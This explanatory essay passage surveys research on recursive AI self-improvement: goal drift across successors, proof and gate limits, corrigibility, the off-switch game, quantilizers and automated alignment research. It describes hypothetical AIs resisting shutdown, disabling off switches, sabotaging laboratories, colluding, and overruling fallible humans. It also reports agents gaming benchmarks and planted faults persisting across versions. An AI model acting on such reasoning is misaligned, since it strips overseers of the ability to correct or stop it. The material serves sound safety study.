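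Giving the successor the same training wouldn't solve this. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to care about bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and learns to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never cared about paperclips as such. It now has to compete with a powerful rival for the metal it wants to bend.

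Salib describes an experiment in which a simpler system learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. The AI had learned to value the keys themselves, so it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

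Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. He expects recognising the risk to be easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and aligning a successor to be hardest, since nobody has managed it. He therefore predicts that progress will pause when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

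AI already contributes to AI research without any sign of such reluctance. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, because people decide what today's systems work on, and he exempts tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals. But the exemption makes his argument less reassuring, since people could use such tools to advance self-improvement considerably, regardless of what a more independent AI would prefer.

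Some improvements would also put an AI's goal at little risk. Salib agrees that faster hardware is one of them, though he thinks an AI that ran much faster might come to have different priorities. He is more doubtful that making copies is low-risk. If an AI cares about how much metal *it* bends, an exact copy would care about how much metal the copy bends, so the two would compete.

Building a successor can be worthwhile for an AI even if the successor might not share its goal. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of achieving its goal without a successor. A successor would have a 90% chance if it shared the goal and no chance if it didn't. The AI should build it if the probability that it shares the goal is more than one in three. Now suppose that people are about to replace the AI with a newer model, so its chance of achieving the goal if it waits is only 9%. It should then build the successor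 if the probability of a shared goal is more than one in ten. Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running old models.

His answer is that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might agree with each other to hold back, and might also sabotage human research to stop anyone else from building a stronger system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AIs can cooperate on a large scale, though they did so to pass tests. But AIs that secretly sabotaged laboratories would already be out of human control, so it is doubtful that this outcome would count as safe.

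### Why a system can't fully trust its equal

An AI would have less reason to hold back if it could check a successor before switching it on. The strictest form of checking is mathematical proof. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help it achieve its goal. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.)

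Some rewrites would be easy to approve. For a new sorting routine, it is enough to prove that it always gives the same results as the old one in less time. Approving a successor that will make its own decisions is much harder. An example is a system that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and is designing a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

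1. The system can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it wouldn't need the successor.
2. It therefore has to argue in general terms: the successor will do only what it has proved safe, so whatever it does will be safe.
3. That argument assumes that anything the successor can prove is true.
4. The successor uses the same axioms, so the system would have to prove that its *own* proofs are always right.
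5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, the system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

The system can therefore approve only the successor's actions that it has already proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. The theorem is easiest to believe for a false statement such as 0 = 1. Suppose a system could prove "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, it could conclude that it never proves 0 = 1. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can produce.

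In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*. A system can avoid it by building a successor with weaker axioms, because stronger axioms can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

The obstacle affects only systems that require proof. People trust their own arithmetic without having proved it consistent, and an AI could rely on strong evidence in the same way, though it would have to accept some risk in every round. If each successor has a 99% chance of sharing its maker's goal, and a lost goal never comes back, the goal has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 rounds. If the risk instead halved every round from 1%, because the systems got better at checking, the chance would stay at about 98% however many rounds there were. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

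An AI built from a neural network would have to know what its goal is before it could preserve that goal in an improved version. Salib points out that a network's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and that neither people nor AI can yet read them reliably. The training reward is easy to copy, but the system may have learned a different goal from it.

### When a goal loses its meaning

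A goal may also fail to carry over because the system learns something new about the world. Eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things into cold ones. Suppose an AI uses this theory and has the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a house, because its owners want to be warm. The AI then discovers that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist.

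The AI could conclude that its goal is impossible and so have no reason to do one thing rather than another. It could take "caloric" to mean temperature and keep the rooms warm, or take it to mean total heat energy and fill the cellar with tanks of lukewarm water, because water holds far more heat than air. While the AI was only heating the air in the same rooms, both meanings led to the same actions, so it can't tell from experience which is right.

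Researchers call this an *ontological crisis*, from "ontology", a view of what exists. Everitt and colleagues' model avoids it by defining goals in terms of the agent's own actions and perceptions, which still exist after any discovery in physics. But an agent whose goal depends only on its perceptions can satisfy that goal by holding a match under the thermometer.

People usually adjust to such discoveries without trouble. When scientists abandoned the caloric theory of heat, people still wanted warm houses, and an AI that had learned from human writing would probably translate its goal into the new theory as people did. It would have less guidance where people disagree. If it became possible to copy a person's mind into a computer, an AI told to keep everyone alive would have to decide whether that included the copy.

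A goal can change even when a system only makes it more precise. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess player whose designers also want it to play draughts. To choose between the games, the system needs a weight for each. If the designers never specified the weights, the system has to choose them, and its successors will inherit them as part of the goal.

### Whether an automatic gate could check

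Since a system may be unable to verify its successor, people might prefer an independent gate that decides which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on automatic gates that are required to accept every real improvement, reject every other change, and always reach a decision.

For any such gate, they construct a candidate that defeats it. The present system always answers a certain question incorrectly. The candidate contains a copy of the gate, and when asked that question, it first runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate gives the wrong answer, and if the gate rejects it, the candidate gives the right one. The gate therefore either accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

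A program can refer to its own code in this way because of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved. Moser and colleagues show that several obvious remedies also fail:

- **Chance.** A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate can't exist either.
- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.
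- **Search.** The gate might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, without judging them all. Some lists would still defeat it.

The proof covers any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. Faithfulness to a goal is such a measure if people judge it by behaviour, so the limit applies to goal preservation as well as ability.

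Moser and colleagues say that the mathematics is old and that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a program that can decide such questions about every other program. It is a worst-case result that doesn't prevent self-improvement or rule out useful gates for more limited kinds of change.

A gate can also meet just one of the requirements, either by rejecting every change, so that no bad one gets in, or by accepting every change, so that no good one is missed. The Gödel machine is a more useful compromise. If its axioms are true, it accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real ones. A developer who cared mainly about safety could accept that, since missing an improvement gives up some ability but leaves the old system in place, though a developer in a race might not.

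The theorem doesn't apply to human reviewers, because a person isn't a program that follows fixed steps to a guaranteed answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But the exemption doesn't show that people would judge better. A system that could predict its reviewer well enough could try the same trick on a person. Anthropic has also already found that human review is a bottleneck.

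### What time limits restore

Developers can block the self-referential trick by limiting how long the gate tests each candidate and how many candidates it considers. A candidate built to do the opposite of what the gate decides has to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes longer than the time allowed for testing one candidate, so it scores zero. Moser and colleagues prove that, within these limits, a gate can find an improvement whenever the candidates include one, and never accept anything else.

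However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show what can go wrong with a system that has to complete a set of tasks. With ten tasks, the system first gets all ten right, but too slowly for the test to count any of them. In each round, it learns to do one task quickly and loses the ability to do another.

| Round | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
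|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises from 0 to 5, so every round passes the gate, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. The damage comes from choosing successors by a proxy, one small step at a time. The system's goal never changes, and no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone.

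The example is artificial, since few developers would start with a system that failed every timed test. But quick tests can miss more than slow work. A successor might also lose the habit of asking permission if no test checked for it. Moser and colleagues suggest using quick tests in most rounds and a much longer test occasionally, which would expose the loss in the table. They don't know how quickly a system could drift if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

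### Drift in real improvement loops

Experiments on drift are recent and small. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, ran up to 20 rounds of improvement on each of 189 tasks, using an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tracked drift with a "Goal Drift Index", which combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's answers. They used a small set of trial runs to set 0.44 as the threshold for unacceptable drift.

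| Type of task | Gain in quality | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift stayed below the limit for all three types of task, but the loops stopped automatically if they crossed it, which helped keep the averages low. Drift tended to rise over the rounds in 68 of the 189 tasks and stayed level or fell in the other 121. In more than half of the rule violations, the model made something up, and most of the rest involved overconfidence. Rules that a computer can check easily, such as the requirement that code be valid, survived every round, while honesty, which is harder to check, held up less well.

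These results are weak evidence about whether a system would keep its goal. The index compares answers, which can change a great deal while the goal behind them stays the same. A system could also acquire a new goal and hide it by answering as before. Sahoo and colleagues' main figures come from loops with the safeguards switched on, so they don't show how much worse the results would have been without them. The paper is also inconsistent about a basic result, giving the share of tasks that settled within 20 rounds as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

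An experiment by Roesner and Kohno gives clearer evidence that a fault can pass from one version to the next. The experiment, described in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), used a system called Hyperagents, in which one agent can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of improving that agent. Roesner and Kohno planted benchmark tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed. The improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine.

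Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The fault could survive without the system resisting correction, because a benchmark that measures only whether code works may not reward a system for removing an instruction that makes the code unsafe.

Pu and colleagues also cite work by Song and others in which the scores used to accept changes rose while an independent measure of correctness fell. Moser and colleagues' table shows the same pattern, but Song and others found it in a working system.

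None of this shows that an AI's goals drift over many rounds of self-improvement. Gong and colleagues point out that a single round of training can change a model's priorities without showing drift across updates. To show drift, researchers would have to find that the new priorities persisted and affected later decisions. This is harder to test if the system can also revise its own gate, because a higher score may then mean only that the standard has changed. To check, researchers would need to judge every version by the same outside test, which the system could not alter.

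## Goals designed to tolerate mistakes in their specification

Since designers will probably make some mistake in specifying a goal, researchers have looked for designs that would stay safe despite it. Each design still depends on people getting something right, so it helps only if that part is easier to get right than the goal itself.

### A system that is unsure of its goal

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, blames the danger on the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. Like Omohundro, he expects a superintelligent machine of this kind to stop people from switching it off, though many researchers say people could always do so. He proposes instead a machine that tries to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is.

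*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this idea as a game between a robot and a person. The robot has a possible action. It can act immediately, giving the person no chance to intervene; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person, who knows which it is. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 5 on average. A robot whose only goal is the person's welfare therefore leaves its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who always decides correctly is never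 worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The robot defers because the person's decision is evidence about whether the action is good. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would be equally likely to strike whether the action was good or bad, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself from lightning.

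Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth:

*½ × (1 − e) × 10 + ½ × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e*

This is more than 1 only when *e* is below 4/9, or about 44%. Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

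The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident that its action is good. In the table, the action is always worth either +10 or −8, and only the probability the robot assigns to +10 changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
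| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

A robot that is 99% sure would overrule someone who is wrong once in a hundred decisions.

The main objection to Russell's design is what MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to find out, and once it has learned enough, it has no more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their result could fail if the robot can learn from anything besides the off switch. The robot might disable the switch, study people in some other way and then decide for itself. A system that foresaw this could resist being shut down so that it could finish learning.

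Defenders of the design reply that a system which has correctly learned what people want is right to ignore someone who presses the button by mistake. The objection matters if the system has confidently learned the wrong thing, which can happen if the designers left the true goal off the list of possibilities. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, but it could learn everything about colours without finding out that people don't want the paperclips.

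More evidence about people wouldn't necessarily help, since the same behaviour can fit many different goals. Uncertainty therefore protects people only from mistakes the designers allowed for.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models a mistake of this kind, using the same approach as the off-switch game. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the system's formula for what people value. Half of these errors are harmless. In the other half, which make up 5% of all cases, the system does something that leaves people worse off by 50, whatever they tell it. It still treats a shutdown instruction as evidence, but under its faulty formula, going ahead scores best whatever the evidence. These cases lower the average result by 2.5. People can gain at most 2 in the game, so they would be better off without the system. OpenAI's reversed reward shows that engineers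 do make this mistake.

The theorem also makes demanding assumptions about how the system thinks. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a system might not value learning. If it gives extra weight to the worst case, it may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. For the theorem to apply, the system would also have to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, but doing this exactly takes too much computation in general. It might also mishear the person, and in the game a misheard "no" is as bad as a mistaken one. Neth concludes that deference isn't guaranteed, but this doesn't settle how often a real system would defer.

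Designers could try to keep the system less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain, so removing the uncertainty isn't an option either.

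### A system that accepts correction whatever its goal

*Corrigibility* is a system's willingness to let its designers correct it or shut it down. It is most valuable if it doesn't depend on the goal being right. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out what this would require, and Carey summarises their conditions. A corrigible system should:

- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button
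- have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it
- have no incentive to press it itself
- have an incentive to build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.

It is hard to stop a system from resisting shutdown without making it seek shutdown. Suppose a system expects a reward of 10 for finishing its job. If it gets nothing when people shut it down, it gains by blocking the shutdown button. If its designers offer it 20 for being shut down, it gains by pressing the button itself or frightening someone into pressing it.

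The obvious compromise is to give the system a utility of exactly 10 either way, a method called *utility indifference*. Carey shows that the system would still dismantle the button if it could gain even 0.01 by using the parts for something else, and would leave the button alone only if dismantling it lost some utility, even 0.01. Designers can't count on dismantling the button always lowering the system's utility.

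An indifferent system also has no particular reason to give its successor a shutdown button, which is a serious weakness in a system that improves itself. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and his colleagues proved that their designs failed the condition about building other systems and concluded that the problem was wide open.

A simpler method is to build the system so that it must stop when someone presses the button, whatever it calculates. In Carey's game, this lets people stop the faulty system before it does harm, and raises the average result from below zero to 0.9. The designers need only one small part to work, and they might be able to check that part thoroughly. But if the system can find a course of action that gives nobody a chance to press the button, the faulty version takes it and the average falls below zero again.

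The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a design that might avoid the fragile balance. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it, the system would have *incomplete preferences*, with no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. Unlike exact indifference, this kind of gap usually remains when one option improves slightly. Someone who can't choose between two careers, for example, usually still can't choose after one employer adds a pound to the salary. A system with a similar gap in its preferences wouldn't dismantle its button for a gain of 0.01. Designers would still have to train a system to have this gap, and the system would have to keep it through later improvements.

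*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for converting any goal into a version that accepts updates. Unlike the off-switch result, the method doesn't require a system that already tries to serve people. The paper claims that the method meets every condition from 2015 except the one about building other systems, and adds an extension for that one. However, the method relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and to make sure that the shutdown does no harm. If the original goal is wrong, the system might obey every instruction but keep people from learning that they should give one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a related risk with systems that learn from corrections, which can gain by manipulating people into making changes that remove obstacles to a high score.

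Paul Christiano is more hopeful that ordinary training could produce corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* summarises his idea that developers could reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. He thinks the result might be stable, because a system that mostly accepted correction would let people fix its remaining faults and so make it more corrigible.

Developers already train models to stay within their permissions, with mixed results in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither model is a test of Christiano's claim about stability, because people decided what to change after each round of training.

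### Describing how to find the goal

Designers could describe how the system should work out its goal instead of stating the goal themselves, an approach called *indirect specification*. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The system would act on the wishes that people would share if they knew more and thought more clearly.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A system that follows instructions hands over box A, while one that follows the person's extrapolated wish hands over box B.

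This design could correct some of the errors that Yudkowsky called philosophical failures. If the goal is whatever people would want with better information, a system that was promoting communism would stop when given evidence that communism makes people poor.

The designers still have to specify the procedure itself, including whose wishes count, how much extra knowledge to assume and what "thinking more clearly" means. The imagined people might reach different values depending on what they learned first. The system would also have to separate people's wishes from their mistakes, which it can't do from their choices alone. If the designers got the procedure wrong, the system would have the same reason to resist changes to it as it would have to resist changes to any other goal.

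The procedure could be much shorter than a full account of human values, which leaves fewer places for a mistake. Yudkowsky also wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to change the procedure. If the designers forgot to count children, for example, the adults would presumably want to include them on reflection, and the system could then do so. This repair works only if the first version is good enough to predict that wish.

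Nobody has written the procedure precisely enough for a computer to run. Developers could ask a language model to guess what people would want on reflection, but the guess would be a proxy, like the moral judgements that Barnett suggested using as a goal.

### Limiting how hard the system tries

If designers can't find the mistake in a goal, they can make the system less likely to exploit it. One way is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues suggest. It ranks the possible actions by score, keeps a top fraction and picks one of those at random.

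A hypothetical list contains 1,000 plans that a sensible person might suggest. Of these, 999 are harmless, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the system scores them correctly. The last plan would be a disaster, but a flaw in the goal gives it a score of 101.

| How the system picks a plan | Chance of disaster | Average value of the harmless plans it might pick |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 0.1% | 50 |
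| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 95 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 99.6 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | None |

Picking at random from the top 10% of plans captures most of the benefit and avoids the disaster 99 times in 100. The designers don't need to know which plan is dangerous or why the goal overvalues it. This method makes any given plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all plans. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times, so if one plan in a billion were disastrous, the risk would be at most one in ten million.

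The guarantee depends on how rare disastrous plans are in the original list. If one plan in fifty were disastrous and the goal mistakenly ranked them all highest, the top 1% would contain only disastrous plans. Designers could limit the list to things people already do, but then it might contain no plan that needs superhuman ability.

How much performance the system loses depends on how rare the best plans are. In the table, a system that picks at random from the top 10% scores about 5 points lower than the best harmless plan. Suppose instead that one of the 1,000 plans would cure a disease and the other harmless ones were worthless. The same system would pick the cure only 1% of the time, because the random choice that protects people from a disastrous plan also keeps the system from reliably choosing the best one.

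People could run the system repeatedly until it found the cure, but the risk of disaster would grow with each run. If each run carried a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 runs would be about 63%. People could review each plan before the system carried it out, but this helps only if they can recognise a disastrous one. Having a system design its own successor is a particular problem because a successor with no limit on its optimising power might score very well and so appear near the top of the list.

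The limits developers already use when training language models are looser than a quantilizer's. Developers set them by trial and error, which requires noticing when a model has started to exploit its goal.

### Having AI do the alignment research

The off-switch game and the conditions for corrigibility come from mathematical models, and coherent extrapolated volition is still an informal proposal. But researchers have tried using AI to improve the alignment of real models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

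For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. Another AI then checked the code. If it approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. The agents shared their findings, but they couldn't see the test questions or have the small model copy a stronger one.

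The agents reduced all ten failures. In each case, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all of a set of longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

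Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each result and the researchers couldn't. Each winning method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

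One smaller experiment is closer to self-improvement because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures in the study, and the gap in ability between the two models was small.

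A monitor detected the agents cheating at the research itself in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

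They chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, and say the results may not extend to research that is harder to judge. For a new kind of failure, an agent would have no benchmark to work towards. Some failures may also appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment research could then fall behind research on ability, where results are easier to measure.

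Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, focus on the work that is harder to judge. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe, and argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong verdict even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Someone has to judge what the experiments imply about a system that can't be safely tested in the situations that matter most, and people do this unreliably.

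Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose an AI writes ten papers that each support the safety of its successor, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Copies of one model share training and blind spots, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

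They also expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training a model to produce research that people approve of removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to that model that it is being tested.

Human research contains undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, and gave up the idea only after new experiments and a better theory. Scientists correct such errors when their predictions fail, but here they might discover the failure only after releasing a dangerous system. One remedy is to train AI on questions people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to questions they can't. Another is to break a hard question into easier ones,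 for instance by having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues find unsolved problems with both. People can't easily confirm that the judgement has carried over, and some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge. They suggest testing review methods by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them.

Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument, because people chose the ten failures, selected the benchmarks and decided what the scores meant. Bowkis and colleagues think AI can't yet be trusted to do that part of the work.

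Conitzer objects to handing over that part as well. He calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that does it would be "the last bit of alignment work we do". Once people stop taking part, the system they started is either aligned or it isn't. He adds that having the system consult simulated people wouldn't solve this unless the simulation were perfect. Otherwise it would rely on a learned model of people, which is the kind of thing designers would already have tried to build into an aligned AI.

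A supporter could answer that the last human step might be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. People would need to align only a research system of roughly human ability, which they could test at length. Each system would then have to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. This depends on small errors not building up over the rounds, and the same uncertainty affects goal preservation. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment would be "better than nothing" if people start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". It seems to him that even the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.
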